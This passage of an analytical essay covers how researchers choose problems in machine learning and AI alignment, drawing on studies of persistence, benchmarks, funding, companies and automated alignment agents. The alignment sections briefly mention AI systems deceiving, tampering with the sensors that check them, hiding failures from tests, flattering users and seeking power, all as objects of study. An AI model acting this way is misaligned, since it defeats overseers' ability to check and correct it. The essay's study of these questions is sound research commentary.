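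*The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology* (Rappa and Debackere, 1991) reports that, among 377 academics from the survey, nearly 70% of the pioneers had been students when they began, compared with 54% of later entrants. Student pioneers gave much the same reasons for their choice as other pioneers, even though students have no reputation to lose. They were slightly less influenced by intellectual appeal, and more by the chance to start a company.

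These answers fit the idea that pioneers follow their taste, but pioneers and later entrants chose under different conditions. Someone who took up neural networks in 1975 could hardly have been attracted by plentiful funding or other people's successes, because there was little of either. A low rating for funding may therefore reflect conditions in the 1970s more than the person's own preferences.

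The survey also missed everyone who had given up. Suppose 100 people entered the field in 1970, half out of interest and half because it seemed a promising career. If 60% of the first group and 10% of the second were still publishing in 1989, 30 of the 35 who remained, or 86%, would have entered out of interest.

Rappa and Debackere acknowledged that memory could distort the answers, so they also asked how long people were willing to keep going if progress stayed at its current rate. Pioneers said more than ten years, and later entrants said two to five. That is strong evidence of the pioneers' commitment, though people who have spent 15 years on a subject also have more to lose by leaving it.

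Later entrants may have been responding to evidence rather than fashion. Rappa and Debackere treated other researchers' successes as a social influence, but a success is also evidence that a method works. Someone who ignored neural networks in 1975 and took them up in 1988, after researchers had learned to train networks with several layers, may have judged the evidence well both times.

### Staying put after 2012

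In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won a contest to recognise objects in photographs. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for about 15% of images, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, soon displaced the statistical methods that had dominated the field.

Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, studied 5,359 researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, two of the field's leading conferences, between 2003 and 2012. They followed the researchers' papers there from 2003 to 2022. For each year, they compared the text of a researcher's new papers with that of earlier ones and scored the similarity from 0 to 100. This score, which they called persistence, averaged about 41.

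They measured impact by ranking each paper's citations against other papers from the same conference and year. In simplified form, their model is

citation rank = *β*<sub>1</sub> × persistence + *β*<sub>2</sub> × persistence × *after* + other factors,

where *after* is 1 from 2013 onwards and 0 before. The other factors include the researcher's earlier results and collaborators, along with fixed differences between researchers and between years. In the full model, *β*<sub>1</sub> is close to zero and *β*<sub>2</sub> is −0.177. Before 2013, then, persistence had no clear relationship with impact. Afterwards, ten more points of persistence went with a citation rank about 1.8 percentile points lower. Other versions of the model put *β*<sub>2</sub> between −0.16 and −0.20, which is roughly 1.6 to 2 points.

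Persistent researchers also published more. After 2013, a persistence score ten points higher was associated with about 0.28 more papers a year at the two conferences. A researcher who scored 60 instead of 30 would on average rank about five percentile points lower in citations but publish 0.8 more papers a year. When Bao and colleagues multiplied the number of papers by their citation rank, the product rose with persistence, so a researcher who wanted to produce as much cited work as possible had a reason to persist.

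The models explain at most about 3% of the variation in citation rank, so persistence is almost useless for predicting how well cited a particular researcher's papers will be. They explain up to 70% of the variation in the number of papers, but collaboration alone accounts for 61%, because people who write more papers have more co-authors.

The link between persistence and output could partly result from how persistence was measured. Bao and colleagues compared equal amounts of new and old text, so they compared one new paper with one randomly chosen old paper, but four new papers with four old ones. If a researcher always divides her work equally between two subjects, the old paper in a one-paper year will be on the other subject half the time. In a four-paper year, each set of papers will include both subjects seven times out of eight, so the texts will look more alike even though her interests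 haven't changed. Bao and colleagues got similar results with a measure based on 30 topics, which doesn't require equal amounts of text, but it has a related weakness because a single paper can give a poor picture of someone's usual mix of topics.

Their measure also combines problem and method. A speech recognition researcher who switched from older statistical methods to deep learning would count as having moved away from earlier work, even though the problem was the same. The study is therefore better evidence about what researchers lose by keeping an old method than about what they lose by keeping an old problem. This helps reconcile it with the pivot penalty, because a biologist who changes subject usually gives up useful expertise, whereas many machine-learning researchers could keep their problem and replace a declining method with a better one.

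Bao and colleagues report that successful researchers and long-standing teams adapted more slowly. The evidence is much stronger when success is measured by output rather than citations. Each extra paper in the previous year was associated with three to four more points of persistence, while moving from the bottom to the top of the citation ranking was associated with less than two. The main models compare the same researcher in different years, so they mostly show that people stayed closer to their earlier work after a productive year. Simple comparisons between researchers showed the same tendency. Prolific researchers may have been reluctant to give up work that was going well, or they may have had several unfinished papers on it.

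### Fashion or a better method?

Researchers who moved to deep learning may have been following a fashion or responding sensibly to a method that worked. Citations alone can't show which. Suppose an old method solves one problem in ten, and each solution gets 20 citations. A researcher who uses it can expect two citations per attempt. If a new method solves three problems in ten, its users can expect six. But they can also expect six if the new method still solves only one in ten and each solution gets 60 citations because the method is fashionable. In both cases, researchers have a reason to switch, and those who don't can expect fewer citations.

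Bao and colleagues tried to remove the effect of popularity by comparing papers on the same topic in the same year. The penalty for persistence shrank by about a fifth, so most of it doesn't come from working on unpopular topics. But they sorted the whole field into only 30 topics, so two papers on image recognition could share a topic even if only one used deep learning, and readers might prefer that one for its method. The remaining four-fifths of the penalty can therefore include both fashion and real differences in quality.

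The timing is also ambiguous. The citation penalty for persistence was close to zero from 2013 to 2015 and then grew. By 2022, ten more points of persistence was associated with a citation rank about 2.8 percentile points lower. Deep learning improved over these years, but its audience also grew, and the topics of the two conferences became more like those of ICLR, a conference that deep-learning researchers founded in 2013. Reviewers may have learned to recognise better work or come to prefer work like their own, and Bao and colleagues say they cannot separate these explanations.

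The evidence that persistence reduced impact is also weaker than the evidence that it increased output. Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of researchers with similar records before 2013. Afterwards, the more persistent member of each pair published about 0.84 more papers a year on average. Their citation rank was about one percentile point lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

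The best evidence for merit is AlexNet's result, because the contest counted errors on a fixed set of images rather than citations. A researcher in image recognition who saw the error rate fall from 26% to 15% had a good reason to try deep learning, however many colleagues were doing the same. But the result justifies using deep learning where it works better, not everything that researchers later did with it. Too many people can choose the best option, as in the earlier example of two problems and four scientists.

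### Datasets and hardware

Contests like the one AlexNet won let anyone test a new machine learning method on the same data. This is an advantage over many other sciences, where people have to judge a new method partly by its author's reputation. But it also gives researchers a reason to choose problems that have a standard dataset.

In "Reduced, Reused and Recycled" (2021), Bernard Koch, Emily Denton, Alex Hanna and Jacob Foster studied which datasets machine learning researchers used from 2015 to 2020. Their data came from Papers With Code, a website that recorded which papers used which datasets. Researchers on most tasks, though not generally in language research, were concentrating on fewer datasets over time, and they often borrowed datasets made for other tasks. More than half of all recorded uses involved datasets from 12 institutions.

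Researchers in a field can have good reasons to use the same datasets, since results on different data are hard to compare. But they may mistake progress on the dataset for progress on the problem. If a medical-imaging group tests its method on everyday photographs because other groups do, a better score may be weak evidence that the method works better on X-rays. Meta closed Papers With Code in 2025, which removed the easiest way to find out whether research has remained concentrated on shared datasets.

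Success on a benchmark, a standard test, depends partly on the available machines. In "The Hardware Lottery" (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits existing hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is deep learning. Researchers introduced many of its key concepts between the 1950s and the 1980s but lacked the computers and data to use them on a large scale. Graphics processors, developed for video games, turned out to be very good at the calculations that neural networks need.

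The influence of hardware makes it harder to separate fashion from merit. In 2012, deep learning recognised images better than its rivals on the computers available. Another method might have won on different computers, so a researcher who adopted deep learning could have been responding sensibly to a partly accidental advantage.

The advantage is less accidental now. Nvidia's H100 processor, launched in 2022, has circuits designed for transformers, the type of neural network behind most large language models, and the company's next generation of processors has an updated version. A rival method must now compete with one that engineers design hardware for. Hooker's argument is therefore at least as relevant as it was in 2020, although it is hard to show how well a neglected method would have performed on hardware designed for it.

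### Has AI research become narrower?

If researchers all follow a successful method, the field as a whole may study fewer things. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for this in AI papers posted to a preprint website up to August 2020. They used an algorithm to sort the words in the abstracts into several hundred topics, then calculated diversity in several ways. One measure, Rao–Stirling diversity, is

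sum over pairs of topics of *p*<sub>i</sub> × *p*<sub>j</sub> × *d*<sub>ij</sub>,

where *p*<sub>i</sub> and *p*<sub>j</sub> are the two topics' shares of research and *d*<sub>ij</sub> is the distance between them. For three topics with equal shares, each a distance of 1 from the others, the total is 0.33. If one topic grows to 80% and the others shrink to 10% each, it falls to 0.17.

Klinger and his colleagues concluded that the diversity of AI research had stagnated in recent years, even though the number of papers was growing very fast. Computer vision and language had become more prominent, and older, symbolic methods less so. Work on security and on AI's uses and effects in society had also grown, so not every change favoured the subjects where deep learning had first succeeded.

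Later studies show much sharper changes. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. Papers on language models and on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, increased suddenly:

| Year | All papers | Language models | Diffusion models |
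|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8,733 | under 340 (under 4%) | about 128 (1.5%) |
| 2023 | 12,121 | 944 (8%) | about 757 (6%) |
| 2025 | 19,800 | 3,720 (19%) | about 2,101 (11%) |

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, grew steadily over the same period. This suggests that the sudden increases didn't come only from the growth of the conferences. But Khanbayov and Kurban don't try to identify the causes, and a new method that works should attract researchers quickly even if none of them care about fashion.

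They also tested whether anyone could have predicted the surges, by devising four warning signs from data up to 2021 and applying them to later years. The signs flagged 63% of the topics that surged between 2023 and 2025, but only 27% of flagged topics went on to surge. Although that is twice the rate for topics in general, a student who chose a flagged topic hoping to be early would usually have been disappointed.

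Other estimates of how far language models have spread are much higher. *LLLMs (2025)* used a language model to classify papers at ACL, the main conference on language processing, and classified 75% as related to large language models by late 2024. Khanbayov and Kurban gave only about 10% of ACL papers the keyword "large language models" in 2025. The first study counted any paper related to the subject, while the second counted only papers for which the phrase was among the few that best described them. A paper on translating legal documents with a language model could count in only the first study. Language models have probably spread much further as a research method than as a research problem.

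*Eleven Years of BRACIS (2026)* examined 1,046 papers from a Brazilian AI conference. The share with keywords related to language models rose from zero before 2020 to 19% in 2024, but work specific to Portuguese remained one of the most common subjects, with 75 papers. The study suggests that larger international conferences are unlikely to accept this kind of work. Researchers who adopt a popular method can still apply it to problems that matter locally, as long as they have somewhere to publish the results.

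Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025) say in *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* that language models are shifting the topics of major computer science conferences. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) likewise describes computer science as converging on deep learning and generative AI, whereas the variety of topics in physics and mathematics hardly changed after 2022. The same study also shows that measures based on text can easily mislead. Health and life science papers seemed to have become much more alike, but most of the change disappeared once the analysis left out 105 stock phrases, many of them part of standard publishing statements.

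Neglected subjects may also be shrinking as a share of AI research without losing researchers. The five conferences published about eight times as many papers in 2025 as in 2017, so a topic that fell from 20% of papers to 5% would still have grown from about 490 papers to 990. Neural machine translation, once a central subject at ACL, has been roughly flat since 2022. There is therefore good evidence that attention has concentrated, but weaker evidence that researchers have abandoned other approaches.

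### Companies and computing power

Companies influence AI research far more than they influence most of the fields in earlier sections. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) studied 100 of the most cited papers from ICML and NeurIPS, half from 2008–2009 and half from 2018–2019. The share with at least one author from a company rose from 24% in the earlier period to 55% in the later one. When funding is counted as well as authorship, 79% of the later papers had ties to a company and 81% to a university.

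Klinger and colleagues found that AI research involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than academic research and was more influential. Company researchers specialised in deep learning that needs large amounts of data and computing power. They did less work on other AI methods, on health and on the ethical and social effects of AI. Aghion and colleagues' model predicts this pattern.

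Klinger and his colleagues compared organisations and didn't follow people who changed employers, so they can't show how much companies altered anyone's choices. Researchers who already want to work on deep learning have a good reason to join a company that owns thousands of processors. The data also omit research that companies kept secret, which Klinger and his colleagues expected to be mostly applied. If they were right, company research is even narrower than it appears.

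Companies have since become more dominant in building large systems. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* attributed nearly 90% of notable AI models released in 2024 to industry, up from 60% in 2023, but found that universities remained the leading source of highly cited research. Studying a large model can cost much less than building one.

Klinger and his colleagues cite earlier research that described a "compute divide" between companies and their elite university partners on one side and smaller institutions on the other. Such a divide can prevent a group from studying some problems, however interesting it finds them. A university group with eight processors cannot test how a model behaves when trained on a hundred times more data, but it can study a model that somebody else has trained and released.

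Some work has become cheaper than researchers assumed. In "$100K or 100 Days" (2024), Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues reproduced the training of a language model with a billion connections. The original developers used 64 processors for three days. Khandelwal's team needed four processors for 18 days, less than half the total processor time. But a model of that size was already small by 2024 standards. Better methods let academics do more with the same budget, but companies can also use these methods and keep moving to larger models.

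Costs may also help explain the growth of research on the limitations of language models. *LLLMs* found that about one in three papers on language models now deals with their limitations, and that this work had grown even faster than research on language models as a whole. A researcher can show that a model makes errors in arithmetic by asking it questions, without training anything. This research could equally have grown because more people use these models and notice their faults, and publication counts can't separate the two reasons.

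### The reasons that papers and researchers give

Birhane's team also read more than 3,500 sentences from the 100 papers to see how researchers justified their work. They found appeals to performance in 96% of the papers, and appeals to generalisation (working on new data or tasks), efficiency and novelty in most. Only 15% of the papers connected the project to a need in society, and 4% made a rigorous attempt to do so. Two papers mentioned possible harms.

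Authors state the reasons they think will persuade reviewers, as Birhane and colleagues point out. A researcher may have started a project because she hoped to help deaf people follow conversations, then written only about error rates because the conference limit was eight pages. Their study is therefore good evidence of what the field rewards in print, but not of why anyone chose a problem.

The emphasis on performance lasted at least until 2022. Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, searched 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022 for words that express ten values. Abstracts in computer vision and related AI subfields stood out for mentioning performance, generalisation and novelty. AI researchers also mentioned seven of the ten values more often over time, perhaps only because they had learned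 to advertise their work more explicitly. Birhane's team had warned that automatic methods tend to find the values easiest to spot.

The figure for possible harms is probably out of date, because in 2020 NeurIPS began to require a broader impact statement for each paper. Authors can write these statements after finishing the work, though, so more discussion of harm would not show that they had begun to choose different problems.

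For "To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past" (2023), Sireesh Gururaja and colleagues interviewed 26 natural language processing researchers of varying seniority from different kinds of institution. The interviewees described a cycle in which a new method appears, researchers rush to apply it to known problems, the "low-hanging fruit", and the field later turns to harder questions. They also described changes without a clear precedent, including a different culture around benchmarks and growing dependence on a few shared software tools.

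A researcher early in this cycle may be following taste, incentives and evidence at once. For example, the new method might solve a problem that has long interested her and let her quickly finish a paper that reviewers will recognise as important. Advice to students also mixes these reasons. Tang's *How to Choose a Research Topic*, a set of University of Edinburgh lecture slides, lists fun and the wish to learn as intrinsic motives. The extrinsic motives it lists include that everybody is working on the topic, that it leads to jobs and that one's supervisor works on it. Tang also advises students to ask whether they have a way to attack the problem, and having one is a sensible reason to prefer a topic where a new method has just begun to work.

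More recent evidence suggests that many AI researchers have doubts about the field's dominant approach. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people for a 2025 report on the future of AI research. About three-quarters thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that matches people across a wide range of tasks. About two-thirds of respondents were academics, who may be more sceptical than people in companies spending heavily on scaling. AI systems have also improved a great deal since the survey, so some respondents may have changed their minds.

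Researchers who expect language models to fall short of general intelligence can still have rational and sincere reasons to work on them, such as finding them the best available tool for translation or wanting to know exactly where they fail. But the survey is evidence against the simplest explanation for the surge in papers, that most researchers moved to language models because they were convinced that larger ones would eventually do everything.

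## Is AI alignment research likely to differ?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Many alignment researchers say they entered the field because they fear that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. If that is what motivates them, they should care less than other scientists about whether a problem will bring citations, and more about whether solving it would help. Some of the field's funders say they want neglected work. Researchers often publish on blogs and forums, where unusual ideas don't have to get past referees. The field is also young, so few researchers would have to give up a topic they had spent twenty years on in order to work on a new one.

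On the other hand, alignment researchers work under conditions like those that affect what scientists study in other fields. Much of the field's funding comes from a few large donors and AI companies. Researchers submit papers to machine learning conferences and apply for machine learning jobs. Mentors often set newcomers' problems, and many experiments require access to a company's model.

There is little direct evidence about how alignment researchers choose problems. It consists mainly of counts of papers, lists of experts' priorities and arguments between researchers, and much of it covers AI safety as a whole, which also includes subjects such as deliberate misuse. Most predictions about alignment are therefore inferences from biomedicine, physics and machine learning.

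### Do alignment researchers avoid the hard problems?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who favours theory, argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that most of his colleagues work on easy problems instead of those that could decide whether humanity survives.

Wentworth illustrates this with two imaginary newcomers who each spend a few months on a project. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge reach the right answer. He has some small results to show, so he continues and funders keep paying him, even though nobody can easily measure whether he has made AI safer. Wentworth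 concedes that under this model the easy problems could still be the right ones.

He also thinks that individuals flinch away from hard problems. His third newcomer, Carol, realises that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She can't see how to start on that problem, so within seconds she turns to something easier, and afterwards she finds a justification, such as that partial progress is useful or that future AI systems will solve the rest.

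Wentworth tries to explain why most of the field's work is of little use, but assumes that it is and links to other posts for the arguments. The post has no data on how many people gave up hard problems or why. The idea of flinching is also weak because it fits almost any behaviour, as Bourdieu's theory of scientific standing does. If Carol gives a good reason for choosing the easier problem, for example, Wentworth can call it a rationalisation.

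A critical reviewer of the post replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation of tractable problems, and that he is mostly complaining that other researchers' taste differs from his. A more favourable reviewer found the idea of flinching insightful, but argued that people can do great alignment work by following well-developed curiosity and taste, without trying to solve the whole problem directly. Tractable work can build knowledge that makes harder problems approachable. Tumour virologists, for instance, studied viral genes and learned much of what they later needed to study cancer genes in human cells.

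Other critics replied that alignment theorists had too little evidence to check their ideas against until researchers could experiment on real machine learning systems. Current models show some of the failures that worried theorists, such as deception. Wentworth answers that solving easier problems doesn't bring anyone closer to aligning a system far more intelligent than people. They disagree largely about whether findings from today's models will hold for much more capable ones. Researchers can test part of this by applying old methods to each new generation of models, but a system clever enough to hide its failures might pass the same tests.

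If alignment researchers mostly choose quick projects, they may do so because they think time is short rather than out of caution. Suppose a theoretical project takes eight years and has a 10% chance of producing something worth 100, while an experiment takes a year and has a 60% chance of producing something worth 10. The theoretical project has the higher expected value, 10 against 6. But if a researcher thinks there is more than a 40% chance that eight years will be too late, the experiment is the better choice, even if she cares only about the outcome.

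Concern about outcomes could therefore make alignment researchers bolder or more cautious than other scientists, depending on how soon they expect dangerous systems. To test whether urgency or caution explains their choices, someone could ask researchers, before they choose a project, when they expect such systems and which projects they are considering. If those who expect to have decades choose quick projects as often as those who expect to have five years, urgency does not explain the choice.

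### Crowding

In the earlier example of four scientists and two problems, one scientist leaves the smaller problem for the larger because it offers more credit, although the field loses by it. A scientist who also cares about the field's results might stay. Moving raises the scientist's expected credit by 0.67 and lowers the field's expected total by 0.25. If *θ* is the weight the scientist gives to the field's total relative to personal credit, staying is better when

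0.25*θ* > 0.67,

or when *θ* is above about 2.7. The scientist would have to care almost three times as much about the field's results as about credit. Moderate concern for outcomes may therefore not be enough to prevent crowding, at least when the crowding does little harm.

Kitcher's argument about scientists who care only about the truth suggests that strong concern could even make crowding worse. Alignment researchers who read the same forums and share the same goal might all pursue the most promising approach, unless they consider how many others are already working on each problem. This is an inference from models of science in general.

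*Expert Survey* (2025) similarly warns that, without guidance on priorities, newcomers and funders might follow the most visible laboratories or the prevailing approaches, and crowd out less publicised but more valuable work. To provide that guidance, it asked researchers in industry, academia and civil society to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security research for importance and tractability. The ratings alone can't show that crowding out has happened, because they don't measure how many people work in each area. Experts may also rate popular areas highly because many of them have chosen to work there.

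Lists of agreed priorities are even less likely to identify neglected problems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) was meant to record points of broad agreement, and drew on comments from dozens of researchers at universities and AI companies, as well as representatives of governments and civil society. A problem that only five people consider important will probably not appear on such a list, just as a consensus list in biology in 1945 would hardly have included mating between bacteria.

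*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) classified 6,442 papers using 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics. Of these papers, 44.6% matched only safety keywords, 45.9% matched only ethics keywords and 9.5% matched both. This suggests two communities that rarely work on the same problems, though the method probably exaggerates the gap because a paper that matches only one keyword can't count as both. Even if each match were equally likely to be a safety or an ethics keyword, half of the papers with two matches would match only one kind. The figures also don't show whether too many people work on any one problem within alignment.

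Researchers could test for crowding in alignment research by asking experts where one more person would help most and counting the people already working in each area. If newcomers over the next two years mostly joined areas where experts thought an extra person would add little, that would be good evidence of crowding.

### Access to models and data

Studies found that easier access to engineered mice and satellite images brought in new people and new topics. If the same is true of alignment, dependence on AI companies for access should restrict what outsiders study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) points out that only the companies can see users' conversations with their models, reports of safety incidents, the data used to adjust the models and the results of internal tests. A university researcher can run an experiment to test whether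 a chatbot flatters people, but can't find out how often it flatters its actual users.

However, many alignment experiments need only a small model that anyone can download. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, mostly used models with two to seven billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each attempt to improve one took about half an hour on a single processor. They also experimented on an unfinished version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which outsiders could not have done without the company's help.

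Tools should therefore influence the choice of problem less when a failure appears in small public models, and more when it appears only in the most capable models or during long use. The DuPont mice suggest a way to test this. When a company gives outsiders access to a model or its records, researchers could compare how the outsiders' research topics change with how topics change among similar people who didn't get access. If the outsiders' topics change more, lack of access had been restricting them.

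### Does automation favour problems with a score?

Chen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do alignment research themselves. They chose ten alignment failures, including deception, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to help with a harmful request) and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. The agents read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small model with it and checked its score before trying again.

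Each failure had three to five benchmarks that the agents tried to improve. The score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which rewards a method only if it makes progress on all of them. A method that achieved 80% of the possible improvement on one benchmark and 20% on another would score 40%, but one that achieved 80% and 0% would score zero. They also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

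For all ten failures, the agents' top method improved the model on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, which is mild evidence against Wentworth's view. But even those models were far from the kind of system he worries about.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in technical AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose methods, and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, compared with 20% for six researchers. But the 85%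 comes from the agents' best methods, while the 20% is an average of the human methods. The agents' best method on deception was only about 20% better than the best human proposal.

Chen and colleagues chose the failures themselves, so the study shows which problems suited the agents, not which ones the agents would have picked. The researchers looked for failures that already had public benchmarks, and used a benchmark only if the model's original score was between 0.05 and 0.9, where 1 is perfect. The upper limit makes sense because a model that already scores 0.95 has little room to improve. But if a score is the share of safe answers, the limit excludes any failure that occurs in fewer than one in ten tests, even though a rare failure could be the most dangerous.

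Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents have nothing to measure their progress against when a failure has no benchmark. They add that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or because they seemed too minor in weaker models to measure. Edwards described a similar vicious circle with tools for neglected proteins.

Researchers can sometimes study a problem that has no score through a substitute that has one. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) addressed scalable oversight, or how people can supervise AI systems more intelligent than themselves. Agents looked for ways to use a weak model to train a stronger one, as a substitute for a person supervising a superior system. Experimenters can score this work with questions whose answers they know. But they will not know all the answers when the stronger system is more capable than they are, so a good score on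 the substitute could overstate progress on the original problem.

The agents also tended to use the same methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals were to train the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique from the published literature. For power seeking, 95% used another standard method. It isn't clear that this did any harm. Agents that explored more widely did not get better scores, and on some failures the agents switched methods when another worked better. When Chen and colleagues made some agents propose more novel methods, the results in simulated conversations were much better for power seeking but worse for sycophancy.

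It is harder to say how automation will affect which problems people choose. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, and Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, so funders may favor problems that agents can work on. But human researchers may leave those problems to the agents. When the Kinect automated part of motion-sensing research, specialists in the subject worked on a slightly wider range of topics.

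Automation could shift a field's work toward problems with a score even as its researchers move to problems without one. Suppose six of ten researchers work on scored problems and four on unscored ones. Agents then take over the scored problems, doing as much work as 50 people, and all six researchers move to the unscored ones. The share of the field's work that goes to scored problems rises from 60% to 83%, although the number of people on unscored problems has more than doubled. Counts of papers would show only the shift toward scored problems. To find out whether automation narrows researchers' choices, one would have to record how people spend their own time before and after their laboratory starts using agents.

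### Can funders direct the field?

Getting scientists to change topic was expensive for the NIH, but it may be cheaper in alignment. Many machine learning researchers could take up an alignment problem without learning new methods, whereas a virologist who moves to brain tumours has much more to learn. Many machine learning researchers made the opposite change after 2012, when they kept their problem and adopted a new method.

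The closeness of alignment to other machine learning research also makes it easier for researchers to relabel their existing work. A researcher who trains models to follow instructions more accurately can call this alignment, often fairly, and continue as before. The number of applications for alignment funding is therefore a poor measure of how many researchers changed what they work on.

A large funder can also fund many subjects at once. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy, one of the field's main donors, invited proposals in 21 areas of technical AI safety and expected to spend about $40 million. Many applicants could probably find an area close to their existing work, so such a call could enlarge the field without getting anyone to move to a neglected problem.

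Rejection by a funder may matter more in alignment research than in biomedicine, where scientists who lose an NIH grant often seem to find money elsewhere. If a researcher has only two or three possible funders, and those funders consult the same advisers, one negative opinion could end a project. A few donors could therefore have more influence than the NIH over which problems researchers keep working on, even if they are no better at getting people to take up new ones. This is again an inference, and it applies less to professors and company employees, who don't depend on grants for their salaries.

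A funder could test how much its grants influence what alignment researchers work on by following applicants who narrowly won or narrowly missed a grant and checking what each group worked on two years later. The comparison would need to include blog posts and code as well as papers. If the unsuccessful applicants carried on with the same projects, the funder's decisions had less influence than they seemed to. If only the winners continued, the grants determined which projects survived.

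### Careers and mentors

Many alignment researchers work outside universities, so they don't face a tenure decision. They may still have to show results sooner than an assistant professor does, because grants to newcomers can last only six months. Wentworth's story about Alice and Bob is about this kind of pressure, and it would apply even if neither of them were timid.

Suppose 100 people start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones. In any six months, a person on a hard problem has a 40% chance of a visible result and a person on an easy problem has an 80% chance. If *p* is this chance, someone who needs a new result every six months lasts two years with probability

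*p*<sup>4</sup>,

while someone who has a two-year grant and needs at least one result in that time succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>4</sup>.

With six-month grants, about three of the people on hard problems and 41 of those on easy problems remain after two years. With a two-year grant, 87 of those on hard problems and almost 100 of those on easy problems remain. Longer grants could therefore change the field substantially even if, as Myers and Tham found among professors, they hardly change what any individual wants to do. Real funders are less mechanical, and some will renew a grant for someone who has learned a lot without producing a result.

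Publishing on forums should help someone in Alice's position, who can write up what she learned about why the problem is hard without having to get it into a journal. Whether this helps her career depends on whether funders and employers give her credit for it. An alignment researcher who might later want an ordinary machine learning job also has reason to prefer projects that produce conference papers.

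Newcomers may have little choice of problem at first. In MATS, a well-known fellowship programme, they spend a few months working with an established researcher. Studies of engineering doctoral students and postdocs suggest that they often take up their supervisor's topic, so a few popular mentors could strongly influence what the next generation studies. Mentors need projects that a newcomer can finish in the time available, which also favours tractable problems.

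Wentworth puts much of the blame on recruitment. He thinks student clubs have drawn too many ordinary science and engineering undergraduates into alignment, and that the hard problems require roughly the skill of a physics postdoc. A reply based on MATS's figures disputed this. Only about 20% of participants in its previous four or so programmes were undergraduates, and about half of those it accepted were working professionals. In its latest round, student groups brought in fewer applicants than personal recommendations, online courses or posts on social media.

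These figures weaken Wentworth's account of who enters the field, but they don't show what happens to people after they join. To test his selection argument, a fellowship programme could record the problem each participant first wanted to work on, the problem their mentor gave them and what they were doing three years later, even if they had left alignment. His explanation would be much better supported if people who started on hard problems left more often than equally able people who started on easy ones, and gave lack of visible results as the reason.

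### Do AI companies change what alignment researchers study?

Companies have more influence over alignment than over most academic sciences, because they employ many of the researchers and own the systems under study. Aghion and his colleagues' model predicts that companies will direct researchers towards work that is useful to the company. This can include safety work, since an AI system that ignores instructions or helps criminals is bad for business, but companies could neglect problems that would embarrass them or slow them down.

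Strauss and colleagues compared 383 papers on AI safety and reliability from five leading companies with 795 from six American universities, all published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing models before release. Their work on bias declined, and by the end only academics paid attention to bias. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for their safety research than any of the universities.

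Companies seem to have encouraged alignment research, but Strauss and colleagues' definition of alignment covers most of the training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. Some of the papers may be about making a better product, so the growth in companies' alignment research doesn't show that the problems Wentworth has in mind received more attention.

Strauss and colleagues found another gap, but it depends less on who employs the researchers. Only 4% of the company papers dealt with high-risk uses such as medicine and finance, or with problems such as persuasion, misinformation and copyright. They attribute this to commercial incentives, but the figure for universities was only 6%, and academics don't have the same products to protect. Academics may lack the necessary data, or may find these subjects less interesting or harder to publish on. Both figures could also be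 too low, because Strauss and colleagues identified the papers by searching for keywords in titles and abstracts.

The comparison leaves out non-profit organisations, government institutes and independent researchers, who do a good deal of alignment work. It also can't include research that companies don't publish. If companies are less willing to publish findings about harm to their users, the published record will make their interests look narrower than they are.

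Wentworth suggests that companies influence the field by choosing which ideas to support. In his example, the head of an AI company meets two safety researchers. One thinks alignment is too difficult for the company to be racing to build more powerful systems, while the other's views are easier to reconcile with the race. The company adopts a version of the second researcher's views, and neither researcher has to change their mind. This resembles the selection that complicates studies of grants and employers, but the example is a story, not data. Some researchers also join companies because they disagree with them and hope to change them.

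The closure of a research team could help separate the two kinds of influence. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling systems more intelligent than people. Its members took up other work at OpenAI or left for other organisations. If those who left returned to problems they had dropped at OpenAI, the company had been directing their research. If they continued as before, it had probably hired people who already wanted to do that work. The group was small, though, and some members resigned because they disagreed with the company, so a better test would be a reorganisation that the researchers had no part in.
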